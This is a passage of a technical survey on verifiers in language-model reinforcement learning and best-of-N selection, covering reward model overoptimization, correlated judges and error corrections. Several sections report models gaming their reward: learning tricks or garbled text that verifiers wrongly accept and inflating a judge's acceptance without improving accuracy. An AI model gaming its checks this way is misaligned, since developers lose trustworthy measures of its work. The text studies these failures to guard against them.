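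Average accuracy can hide the problems a model has stopped solving. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows individual problems during majority-vote training. Gupta and Joshi report its results for three models, which lost 21.6% of the problems and newly learned only 0.7%, although first-attempt accuracy stayed flat or rose. This can happen if the model becomes more consistent on problems it usually solves and stops finding the rare correct answers to the rest. The paper's method tracks the leading answer's share of the votes and how often the leading answer changes. Neither measure requires an answer key, but a large and stable majority can still be wrong.

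### How far a little outside checking goes

Because the collapse comes from confident mistakes that the model can't detect, a small amount of independent information can prevent much of it. Gupta and Joshi report training results for Chen and colleagues' Lean translation system, mentioned earlier, which checks only the majority answer to each question instead of every answer. One of the three models averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks after this training, compared with 35.56 after training with the true answers, and the results for the other two were similarly close.

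Another option is to obtain correct answers for some of the questions. In a study by Wang and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi cite, labeling 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose them carefully, but not when they chose at random. Suppose the majority answer is wrong on 300 of 1,000 questions. Labeling 200 questions at random would correct about 60 of these errors and leave 240, whereas labeling only questions with wrong majority answers would leave 100. Developers don't know exactly which majority answers are wrong, so the benefit depends on how well their selection method finds them.

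An unreliable check can still help if it only weights the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an external tool to check the sampled solutions and gives more weight to those that pass. Suppose four of 16 answers are correct, six share one wrong result and the other six each give a different wrong result. The tool passes three of the correct answers, one of the six that share a result and five of the rest, so only a third of the answers it passes are correct. If a passing answer counts five times as much as a failing one, the correct result gets 16 votes and the popular wrong one gets 10. The tool's other mistakes do no harm because they are spread over different results.

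Gupta and Joshi report that the tool's precision in these experiments was only 25% to 39%, yet weighted voting did better than plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding every answer that failed the check made results worse, presumably because the tool also rejected many correct ones. A check too weak to decide which answers to accept may therefore still help correct a vote, as long as its mistakes differ from the model's.

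## Using one verifier for both training and inference

A developer who has trained a model with a verifier can reuse the verifier at inference to run a retry loop or pick the best of several answers. This takes little extra work, but it may not improve results much, because the trained model may already produce few answers that the verifier would reject.

### Why a second check may add nothing

Suppose a model initially solves 20% of a task's problems, and all the errors of the verifier from the earlier examples (TPR 0.95, FPR 0.05) are persistent. Training the model to the limit of this filter makes 82.6% of its answers correct, as calculated earlier for repeated rounds. A retry loop with the same verifier can't improve on that, because the verifier accepts the trained model's first answer every time.

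The untrained model also reaches 82.6% in a retry loop, after about four attempts on average. Training avoids the repeated attempts each time someone uses the model, so it may be well worth doing. But training and retrying together do no better than either one alone.

A second verifier with the same error rates but mistakes unrelated to the first's would raise precision to 98.9%, the same as two rounds of filtering with random errors.

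Two different verifiers usually make some of the same mistakes. In the table, the second verifier accepts 95% of the correct answers that reach it and a varying share of the first verifier's false positives.

| First verifier's false positives that the second also accepts | Correlation of the two verdicts on wrong answers | Final precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 98.9% |
| 25% | 0.21 | 94.8% |
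| 50% | 0.47 | 90.0% |
| 75% | 0.74 | 85.7% |
| 95% | 0.95 | 82.6% |

Even a modest overlap in the two verifiers' errors lets through many more wrong answers. If the second verifier accepts a quarter of the first one's false positives instead of a twentieth, the share of wrong answers in the output rises from 1.1% to 5.2%. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found correlations of 0.29 to 0.38 between judges from three model families when they assessed wrong answers to arithmetic problems. In the example, correlations in that range would raise the share of wrong answers to between 7% and 8%.

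If training can exploit the verifier's errors, the trained model can be worse than the untrained one even when the user sees only accepted answers from both. Suppose training has taught the model a trick that the verifier always accepts, and 90% of its answers now use the trick and are wrong. The other 10% are like the answers the verifier accepted before training. Only 8.3% of the trained model's accepted answers are correct, compared with 82.6% of the untrained model's. Adding a second, independent verifier would raise these figures to 63% for the trained model and 98.9% for the untrained one.

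### How optimizing a score can lower quality

A reward model gives answers a score instead of a pass or fail, so a language model can keep raising its score after nearly all its answers have become acceptable. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this affects true quality. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

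They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-N, it depends only on the number of samples:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

With natural logarithms, this gives 1.8 for 16 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these two curves:

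best-of-N: R = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: R = *d*(α − β log *d*)

R is the change in gold score compared with the original model. The constant α measures how much true quality improves at first, and β measures how quickly that improvement wears off. Both depend on the reward model and take different values for the two methods. The researchers chose the best-of-N curve using data for up to 1,000 samples, then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

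The best place to stop is where the slope of the gain is zero. For best-of-N, this is *d* = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the optimum is *d* = 2, or about 147 samples, and the gain is 1. At about 22,000 samples, the gain has fallen to 0.75. For reinforcement learning, the optimum is *d* = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is β*d*.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, on which its scores become unreliable, because noise alone would not explain it. If a score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing higher scores still improves quality, but by less than the score suggests. When quality and noise have equal variances, quality rises on average by half as much as the score. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, but a larger language model reached its best gold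 score at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one.

Later work supports the general shape of the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which best-of-N got worse beyond 16 samples when 25% of the preference labels were wrong, about the rate at which human annotators disagree.

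### Adding selection to a trained model

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and best-of-N both reweight the original model's answers in favour of high scores, as *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) notes in its review of the theory. Training to completion with a penalty of weight λ multiplies the probability of an answer with score *r* by e^(*r*/λ), apart from a constant. Reweighting again with the same score and strength makes the factor e^(2*r*/λ), the same as training with half the penalty. Selection after training is therefore like training for longer, and it can push the model past the optimum.

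As an example, suppose the true gain is *s* − *s*²/4, where *s* is the average score in standard deviations above the untrained model's. Best-of-16 raises *s* by about 1.77 if scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the true gain when training stops at different points.

| Score after training | True gain, one answer | True gain, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | 0.00 | 0.99 |
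| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

A developer who trains a model until its individual answers score best, then uses the same verifier to select among 16 answers, loses most of the improvement. Selection alone would have gained almost as much as the best training run. A developer who plans to use both has to stop training earlier, at a point that looks too early when each answer is tested on its own.

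The example assumes that both methods follow the same curve and that training does not narrow the spread of scores. Gao and colleagues studied the methods separately and found that they differ considerably in how much KL divergence they use, but much less in how true quality relates to the proxy score. Reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. The figures in the table are therefore only a rough guide, but a model that has already gained more from a score can probably gain less, safely, from selecting on that score.

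Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit that applies to both uses together. Let σ be the spread of true quality among answers, K the allowed KL divergence, M the number of human comparisons, and *p* the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The gain in true quality is then at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2*p*M)))

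The limit holds for any way of choosing answers based on those comparisons, including training a model and then selecting among its answers. A second reward model trained on the same comparisons can't raise the limit, and new comparisons raise it only slowly. If *p*M is 1,000, doubling the data raises the second part of the limit by only about 4%.

The proof assumes that each answer's quality is independent of every other's, so comparisons give no information about answers outside the data. Real reward models do generalize to new answers, but a curve of this form still explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results when Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model.

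### Score inflation with and without training

Zhou studied a more direct kind of sharing, in which a model trains on its own verdicts. For each of a set of school arithmetic problems, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers and judged them without seeing the correct one. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. After two rounds, the judge accepted 93.8% of test answers, up from 71.6%, while the share of test answers that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

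After the model was trained with the judge as its reward, the judge's false positive rate rose from 65% to 91%, and its Youden's J fell from 0.31 to 0.06. At these rates, a retry loop with the judge could raise the untrained model's accuracy from 21% to about 28%, but the trained model's only from 20% to 21%. Training removed nearly all of the judge's value for selection without improving the model. When the reward came from the answer key instead, the judge's acceptance rate was not inflated, and accuracy rose about three points.

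The same inflation appeared without any training. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 competition problems and select the one it judged best. With one candidate per problem, 27% of the selected programs passed the tests, and the share that the model accepted was 20 percentage points higher. With 16 candidates, 29% passed and the gap was 59 points.

Best-of-N does not change the model, so the model must already have tended to write the convincing wrong programs. Zhang cites this result to support the similar conclusion about leaky test suites. A developer can therefore use best-of-N as a quick test before training. If the verifier's acceptance rate rises with N but a more reliable check shows no improvement, training on the same verdicts is likely to go wrong too.

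The effect in Zhou's arithmetic experiment was large partly because the model had to answer with little or no reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20%. The gap between acceptance and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so it can be much larger for a weak model. With full reasoning, the same model started at 84% accuracy, and the gap after training was only 9 points. When Zhou repeated the training with Google's Gemma-3-12B, only three of five runs showed the inflation.

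The problem did not occur when the judge solved each question without seeing the candidate answer, then accepted the candidate only if the two answers matched. With this reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over two rounds of training in three runs. But the judge could reason at length and solved 93% of the questions, which the model in training could not do, so in practice a developer would simply use the judge's answers. The experiment still shows that a generator has difficulty fooling a verifier that reaches its answer independently.

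### Measuring progress with a held-out verifier

In Zhou's experiment, a developer who relied on the judge would have reported that 94% of the trained model's answers were correct. Once a model has been trained to satisfy a verifier, that verifier's acceptance rate no longer shows whether the model's answers are better or just more likely to be accepted. A separate verifier not used in training or selection can show the difference.

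It doesn't have to be perfect. If its error rates are known, its acceptance rate gives an estimate of accuracy:

accuracy = (acceptance rate − FPR) / J

Suppose two verifiers both have a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05 before training, and each accepts 23% of a model's answers. The developer trains with the first verifier and holds out the second. After training, the first accepts 95% of answers and the second accepts 40%. The formula gives an accuracy of 100% from the first verifier's rate and 39% from the second's, up from 20% before training. The model has improved, but about three quarters of the apparent gain came from errors in the first verifier.

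The estimate is reliable only if the held-out verifier's error rates have stayed the same. In Zhou's experiment, the error rates of judges from other model families changed. On the trained model's wrong answers, a Llama judge's FPR rose from 48% to 57% and a Gemma judge's from 76% to 92%. These increases would have raised the Llama judge's overall acceptance rate by about 5 percentage points and the Gemma judge's by about 12, although accuracy had not improved. A judge from a different family may help with selection, as earlier experiments showed, but it did not provide an independent measure of progress here.

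Using the combined judges as the reward made matters worse. Zhou trained the model to satisfy judges from three families at once, and it learned to do so. A larger Qwen judge that was not used in training then accepted 85% of the model's wrong answers, up from 56%. A held-out verifier should therefore use a different kind of evidence, such as an answer key, a hidden test suite or a human reviewer, and not just a different model.

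Using the held-out verifier to choose between training runs also makes its scores less reliable. Picking the best of ten checkpoints (saved versions of the model) is a mild form of best-of-10, so the winning score will be slightly too high. The final score should come from tasks that influenced neither the training nor the choice of checkpoint.

### Reasons to share

The main argument for sharing is that a separate verifier needs its own training data and takes up memory while the generator runs. *Putting the Value Back in RL* (Sareen, Moss and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems with a method called RL^V. During ordinary reinforcement learning, each solution is marked right or wrong against an answer key. RL^V also uses these marks to train the generator itself to reply "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a solution is correct. At inference, the probability of "Yes" is the solution's weight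 in a vote.

On MATH-500 with 512 samples, RL^V was 4 points more accurate than an ordinarily trained model that judged its own answers without practice at judging. It matched that model's accuracy with up to 32 times fewer samples. Its learned verifier was about as accurate as a separate one trained on the same data, so sharing a model had little effect on the verifier's accuracy.

Training one model to both solve problems and judge solutions can make it worse at solving problems. With GRPO, giving more weight to judging raised the verifier's accuracy from about 50% to 80% but cut the model's accuracy on problems from about 54% to 35%. Another reinforcement learning algorithm, Leave-One-Out PPO, avoided most of this loss. The experiments used models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so the tradeoff may differ for larger ones.

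Training and selection partly substituted for each other. On a single attempt, the untrained model solved 34.1% of problems and the trained one 58.6%. Sareen and colleagues found that with many samples and the RL^V verifier, the untrained model came close to the trained one. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* describes a similar result by Wang and Ying for an image generator. Its advantage from reinforcement learning shrank or reversed when the untrained version's output was the best of many images.

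A second argument for sharing a verifier is that training should prepare a model for how people will use it. Suppose model A always solves half of its tasks and never solves the rest, while model B solves every task 30% of the time. With one attempt per task, A solves 50% and B solves 30%. With ten attempts and the verifier from the earlier examples, A still solves 50%, but B solves 87%. Training that rewards each answer separately favours A, although B is better in a retry loop.

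*The Best of N Worlds* (2025) reports this kind of loss on coding tasks, where best-of-N with many samples got worse after RLVR. It instead proposes training the model to raise the expected highest reward among *k* samples, which matches how best-of-N chooses an answer. This works only as well as the verifier does. If the verifier accepted right and wrong answers equally often, model B would remain at 30% and model A would be the better choice.

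Training and inference may also need different verifiers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always the best choice for best-of-N, yet can be worse for training than a less accurate one. A reward model might rank answers perfectly but give them almost equal scores, which is enough to pick the best answer but gives training only a weak signal.

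### Self-trained verification

*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) uses a verifier in a loop that revises answers instead of sampling new ones. The generator writes a solution, and the verifier either accepts it or explains what is wrong. The generator then uses the explanation to revise the rejected solution. The loop stops when the verifier accepts a solution or after a fixed number of rounds.

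An answer key can teach a verifier whether a solution is wrong, but not where the mistake is. Wu and Raghunathan noticed that a model finds mistakes more easily when it can compare a solution with a correct one. They use this to train the verifier:

1. Sample solutions to the training problems from the generator.
2. Give one copy of the model, the student, the problem and a sampled solution, and let it write a verdict and an explanation.
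3. Give a second copy, the teacher, the same material plus the reference solution.
4. Train the student to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to the student's text.
5. Also reward the student when its verdict agrees with the answer key.

After training, the student works without reference solutions. The fourth step uses text the student wrote itself. Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's explanations brought no gain, perhaps because it didn't teach the student to continue from its own mistakes. Rewarding only correct verdicts helped a little.

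The main experiments used Qwen3-8B as both generator and verifier, with up to 20 rounds of revision. Test problems were labeled "hard" if the model solved them in under 20% of 32 attempts and "hardest" if it never solved them. In mathematics, the loop with the trained verifier reached 27.4% accuracy on the hard group and 5.5% on the hardest. An untrained verifier reached 20.6% on the hard group, so the paper's claim that the method roughly doubles accuracy does not hold for that group. Qwen3-32B, which is four times the size, reached 17.8% on the hard group and 2.7% on the hardest without verification.

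The gains were larger on science questions from SciKnowEval, which covers chemistry, biology, physics and materials science:

| Method | Hard | Hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no verification | 11.5% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained verifier | 11.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, self-trained verifier | 42.4% | 21.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, no verification | 25.1% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-235B, no verification | 23.6% | 8.0% |

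Better verdicts account for part of the improvement. On the mathematics problems, the trained verifier's precision was three to five times the untrained verifier's when both accepted the same share of solutions. The explanations also helped. When the researchers replaced all verdicts with correct ones, adding the untrained verifier's explanations raised accuracy on the hard group by 5.2 points, and the trained verifier's explanations added another 3.2.

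In a second stage, called verifier-in-the-loop training, Wu and Raghunathan trained the generator as well. They started with a generator that had stopped improving with further reinforcement learning. It revised its solutions using the frozen verifier's explanations and received a reward if its final answer matched the reference answer. First-attempt accuracy without a verifier rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest. The same amount of extra training without the verifier in the loop produced no gain.

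The verifier never determined the reward. If it accepted a wrong solution, the loop stopped and the generator received no reward, so learning to fool the verifier would not have helped the generator. The experiment is good evidence for using one verifier to give advice during both training and inference, but it does not test whether a verifier can safely provide the reward and then select the answers.

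Results across both groups of problems suggest that practice in revising mattered more than the quality of the verifier. On its first attempt, the generator solved 23.7% of problems before this stage, 29.8% after training with its own criticism, and 31.2% after training with the trained verifier. The difference was larger after 20 rounds of revision, when the self-criticism version solved 39.4% and the version trained with the verifier solved 43.3%. The paper describes the self-criticism version as using no reference solutions, but its reward still came from reference answers.

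### DeepSeekMath-V2

In DeepSeekMath-V2, a model for writing mathematical proofs, the verifier supplies the reward. Proofs in ordinary language have no final answer that a program could compare with a key. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a language model as the verifier, to list the faults in a proof and score it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. Mathematicians scored the first set of proofs, and the verifier's own reward was higher the closer its scores came to theirs.

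A verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the faults it listed. To prevent this, the team trained a second verifier to check whether the listed faults were real. Adding this check to the first verifier's reward raised the average quality of its lists from 0.85 to 0.96, as scored by the second verifier, without making its proof scores less accurate.

The generator writes a proof, then assesses it. Its reward is 0.76 times the verifier's score for the proof plus 0.24 times a score for the assessment. If the proof is worthless, the generator receives 0.24 for rating it as worthless in a sound assessment and nothing for rating it as perfect. If the proof has minor errors, the generator receives 0.62 in total for an honest assessment and at most 0.50 for rating the proof as perfect.

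As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, so the team retrained the verifier in every round on new proofs. The verifier reviewed each new proof many times to label it. The proof received the lowest score from these reviews if the second verifier confirmed the faults found in enough of the reviews that gave that score. If no review found a genuine fault, the proof received a 1. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

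The formula of Gao and colleagues predicts that retraining the verifier during reinforcement learning helps. If a developer divides the same total amount of reinforcement learning into *k* equal stages and trains a new reward model for each, the predicted gain rises by β*d* log *k*. This assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances travelled in each stage add up.

For the hardest problems, the final model checked its own proofs. It started with 64 proofs per problem, reviewed each one 64 times and revised the best, for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 reviews. Repeated reviews catch flaws that the verifier finds only some of the time. If each review has a 5% chance of finding a flaw, the proof passes all 64 only 4% of the time. With a 1% chance, it passes 53% of the time, and if the verifier can't recognise the flaw, the proof always passes.

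Mathematicians then graded the best proofs. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, in which the best human score was 90. Because mathematicians rather than the verifier did the grading, these results are strong evidence that one verifier can serve both training and inference. The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 other problems is weaker evidence, because DeepSeek's own final verifier graded the proofs. Only DeepSeek's generator had trained to satisfy verifiers of this kind, which may have given it an advantage.

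The three systems share different things:

| System | Source of the generator's reward | Check during use | Judge of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL^V | Answer key | The generator's own "Yes" probability | Answer key |
| Self-trained verification | Answer key | A trained verifier | Answer key |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | A trained verifier, updated each round | The generator's own review | Mathematicians for competitions, its own verifier for some other tests |

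DeepSeekMath-V2 is the only system discussed here whose generator could have earned rewards by deceiving the kind of verifier that later checks its work. The team took several precautions at once, so it is unclear which were necessary. They also did not compare the system with one that used a separate verifier for the final check, so it is unclear how much sharing the verifier reduced accuracy.

### A rule for sharing

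Using one verifier for both training and inference is safe if it can still distinguish the trained model's correct answers from its wrong ones. This is most likely when the reward came from another source, such as an answer key, because training then did not reward the model for exploiting the verifier's weaknesses. If the verifier supplied the reward, the developer has to check by labelling some of the answers the verifier accepts and rejects after training, using evidence that comes from neither the model nor the verifier.

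These labels give the trained model's accuracy on a single attempt and the precision of its accepted answers. The same two figures for the untrained model show what training has changed:

- If precision is well above single-attempt accuracy, and no lower than it was for the untrained model, the developer can use the verifier for both purposes.
- If the two figures are about the same, the second check adds nothing, and the computation is better spent on a verifier with different errors.
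- If precision has fallen below the untrained model's, training has exploited the verifier. The developer should return to an earlier checkpoint and repair the verifier before training again.

For a verifier that gives scores, the labels must include answers that won a best-of-N selection with the planned N.

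## Making a verifier more reliable

Repairing a faulty test suite or answer key permanently removes an error, but only on audited tasks. Other remedies add a second check, adjust the training update for the remaining errors, or retrain the verifier. Most reduce one kind of error but leave the others unchanged or make them worse. Gupta and Joshi found no method shown to work against random, persistent and exploitable errors at once.

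### Re-checking rejected answers

Rule-based answer matchers rarely accept a wrong answer, so a second verifier needs to check only the answers they reject. When the matcher rejects an answer, Xu and colleagues' TinyV reads the question, the reference answer and the rejected answer, and can overturn the rejection. They built TinyV by fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 159,000 answers labelled by two larger models. It added about 6% to training time.

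Early in training, the matcher marked every answer wrong in 50% of the groups, while the larger models did so in 35%. About 15% of the questions therefore gave no training signal because of the matcher's mistakes. With TinyV, two Qwen models finished training with average scores 2.6 and 2.8 percentage points higher across four benchmarks.

Most of this gain came from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions the team chose because their answers are hard to check. On the other three benchmarks, the average gain was 0.2 points for one model and 1.6 for the other. The team graded those three with the same matcher, which gives no credit for correct answers in forms it doesn't recognise, so the true gain may be larger. But the team also trained on questions known to cause false negatives, where a second verifier has the most to correct.

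*From Accuracy to Robustness* tested the same arrangement with an ordinary small reasoning model as the second verifier. The combination accepted about three percentage points more of the correct answers than the matcher alone, and its precision stayed above 98%. Training with the combination raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 41.0% to 57.3%, compared with 55.0% for training with the matcher alone, but took 25.7% longer. On general science questions, where the matcher recognised only 47% of correct answers, the combination's advantage over the matcher alone was 3.6 points.

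Cai and colleagues had less success. When they used TinyV to re-check rejected answers, three of their four models ended 1.5 to 1.8 points lower than with the matcher alone, and the fourth ended 0.4 points higher. Their training questions came from DeepScaleR, whose answers are mostly easy to check, but training on the same data set also produced the gain from 55.0% to 57.3%. The second verifier's false positives may explain the difference. Gupta and Joshi point out that TinyV's false positive rate is unreported.

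Checking rejected answers a second time can raise the TPR but can't lower the FPR. Suppose a matcher has a TPR of 0.86 and accepts no wrong answers, and a second verifier accepts 60% of the correct answers the matcher rejected and 4% of the wrong ones. The combined TPR is 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.6, or 0.944, and the combined FPR is 0.04. J rises from 0.86 to 0.904, which can help training. But if the same verifier is used at inference, in a retry loop on a task with a 2% solve rate, precision falls from 100% to 33%.

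### Why better verdicts may barely improve training

Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which a specialised verifier, xVerify, was far more accurate than a common rule-based matcher, but using it as the reward improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

One reason is that random false negatives mainly slow learning. According to Rad and colleagues' equation, when the solve rate is 50%, a model trained with the matcher in the example above learns at 87% of the speed it would with a perfect verifier, and one trained with the second verifier learns at 90%. Persistent false negatives often matter even less, because the model can learn to avoid them.

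Accuracy figures can also exaggerate the improvement. Researchers often test a second verifier only on answers that the matcher rejected, where verifiers differ most, but most answers never reach the second verifier during training.

The new verifier may also bring errors that the model can exploit. *From Accuracy to Robustness* fine-tuned its second verifier to recognise more correct answers. Among answers that the matcher had not accepted, the verifier's TPR rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. But the model being trained learned to exploit its errors, and the best checkpoint scored 55.6%, compared with 57.3% with the less accurate verifier.

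Meaningless symbols or garbled text could fool every tested verifier that wrote out its reasoning. Verifiers that gave a verdict directly were much harder to fool, and a training run with one of them showed no exploitation. Before training with a new verifier, a developer should therefore test it on empty, garbled and generic answers as well as ordinary ones.

### Correcting the update for random errors

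If a developer knows how often the verifier is wrong, the training algorithm can allow for it. Cai and colleagues propose two corrections. The backward correction replaces the verdict *r*, which is 1 or 0, with

corrected reward = (*r* − FPR) / J

With an FPR of 0.1 and a TPR of 0.8, an accepted answer counts as 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 and a rejected one as −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. A correct answer then earns 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0, just as with a perfect verifier. However, the formula increases variance because it divides by J. At a J of 0.2, it makes every difference between rewards five times larger.

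The forward correction needs only the false negative rate. It gives each answer the weight

*w* = *r* − TPR

which is +0.2 for an accepted answer and −0.8 for a rejected one in the example. The average weight of a correct answer is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and that of a wrong answer is 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. Training pushes wrong answers down, and the probability they lose goes to correct ones.

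Both corrections have to bypass GRPO's usual normalisation, which would cancel any change that merely replaces 1 and 0 with two other numbers.

In the experiments with real verifier errors, the team estimated the false negative rate during training by sending a sample of rejected answers to TinyV. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Matcher alone | TinyV re-checks rejections | Re-checks plus forward correction |
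|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The forward correction gained 1.4 to 2.4 points over the matcher alone, but it is less clear why. If errors are random, the uncorrected update already points in the right direction on average and is only smaller by the factor J. Rescaling can help when a KL penalty competes with the reward, because noise weakens the reward but not the penalty. But the forward correction also changes the algorithm by subtracting a fixed number instead of the group's mean. A group in which every answer fails then changes the model, whereas it has no effect in ordinary GRPO.

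Some of the gain may come from this change. In a test with artificial noise, the forward correction worked about equally well whether the developer estimated the false negative rate at 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, when the true rate was 0.2. A method that worked mainly by removing the noise should be more sensitive to that estimate. The backward correction, however, lost accuracy when the estimates were too high.

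Cai and colleagues also tested errors that depended on the answer's format, with a false negative rate of 5% for some formats and 45% for others. Training without a correction lowered the model's score from 20.3% to 17.6%. Training with each of the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%, so the corrections can still work when errors are not entirely random.

Neither correction can repair a wrong answer key. Both give every accepted answer one value and every rejected answer a lower one, so if the key is wrong, the update still favours the wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed in Zhu and Kang's experiment even when it used the true error rates. The same reasoning applies to an exploitable error, since an answer containing the trigger gets the same value as a correct one. No published study has tested either correction against such errors.

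### Requiring several verifiers to agree

To reduce false positives, a developer can accept an answer only if two verifiers accept it. If the verifiers' errors are independent, their TPRs multiply, and so do their FPRs. The table shows the precision of two combined copies of the verifier from the earlier examples on a task with a 2% solve rate. The copies' errors are independent except in the third row.

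| Rule | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 95.0% | 5.0% | 27.9% |
| Both must accept | 90.3% | 0.25% | 88.0% |
| Both must accept, errors correlated at 0.39 | 92.1% | 2.1% | 47.2% |
| Either may accept | 99.8% | 9.8% | 17.3% |

J is 0.90 in every row, although precision ranges from 17% to 88%.

The correlation in the third row comes from Kohli (2026), who in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine language models from seven developers. The judges had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the standard of truth was the majority view of 100 people. When *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent judges that would carry as much information is

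effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

For nine judges and a φ of 0.391, this is 9/4.13, or 2.18. Adding judges with the same correlation cannot raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Choosing judges from different developers helped little, because the average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same developer and 0.39 for pairs from different developers. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46.

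Many of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings that the models share. But ambiguity can't explain the whole result, because the nine judges were again equivalent to only two independent ones on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs where the better answer is known.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, while its members averaged about 67.5%. But the best single judge did equally well on this set and better on the other three, so a panel is mainly useful to a developer who doesn't know which judge is best.

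*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives a somewhat better figure for open models, with ten judges equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Two judges whose training differed only in the random seed had errors with a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Training a second copy of a judge therefore adds less independent evidence than using a different model.

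### Weighting verifiers of unequal quality

A simple vote gives a bad verifier as much influence as a good one. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, started with 33 reward models and judges whose accuracy at picking correct answers differed by up to 37.5 points. Weighting the verifiers using many labels improved accuracy by up to 11.2 points over a plain average of their scores. When only 1% of the data was labeled, accuracy dropped by 20.1% on average.

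Their method, Weaver, instead estimates the weights mostly from how often the verifiers agree. It turns each score into a verdict, discards verifiers that look unreliable, and assumes that the others make independent errors. Under this assumption, the covariance of two verifiers' verdicts is

*p*(1 − *p*) × J₁ × J₂

where *p* is the share of answers that are correct, which Weaver estimates from a few labelled questions. Three verifiers give three such equations, which is enough to solve for all three values of J. If half the answers are correct and the covariances are 0.12, 0.08 and 0.06, the verifiers must have J values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4.

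Shared mistakes distort this estimate. If the first two verifiers often err together, their covariance might be 0.18 instead of 0.12. The calculation would put their J values at 0.98 and 0.73 and the third verifier's at 0.33. It would count their shared mistakes as evidence of quality and give less weight to the one verifier that could correct them.

Weaver selected among repeated samples from Llama 3.3 70B and reached an average accuracy of 87.7%, about the level of o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model of the time. It improved on a majority vote by 13.5%. Running dozens of verifiers on every answer takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a model with 400 million parameters to imitate the verifiers' combined score. The smaller model kept nearly all of the accuracy and cut the computation for verification by up to 99.97%.

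Kohli found almost no benefit from weighting. Established methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even when they could use the correct answers to set the weights. The two results are consistent if weighting mainly limits the influence of poor verifiers. Kohli's judges all had error rates between 28% and 36%, so there was little to gain from favoring one over another, and no set of weights can correct a mistake that every judge makes.

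### Tools and joint scoring

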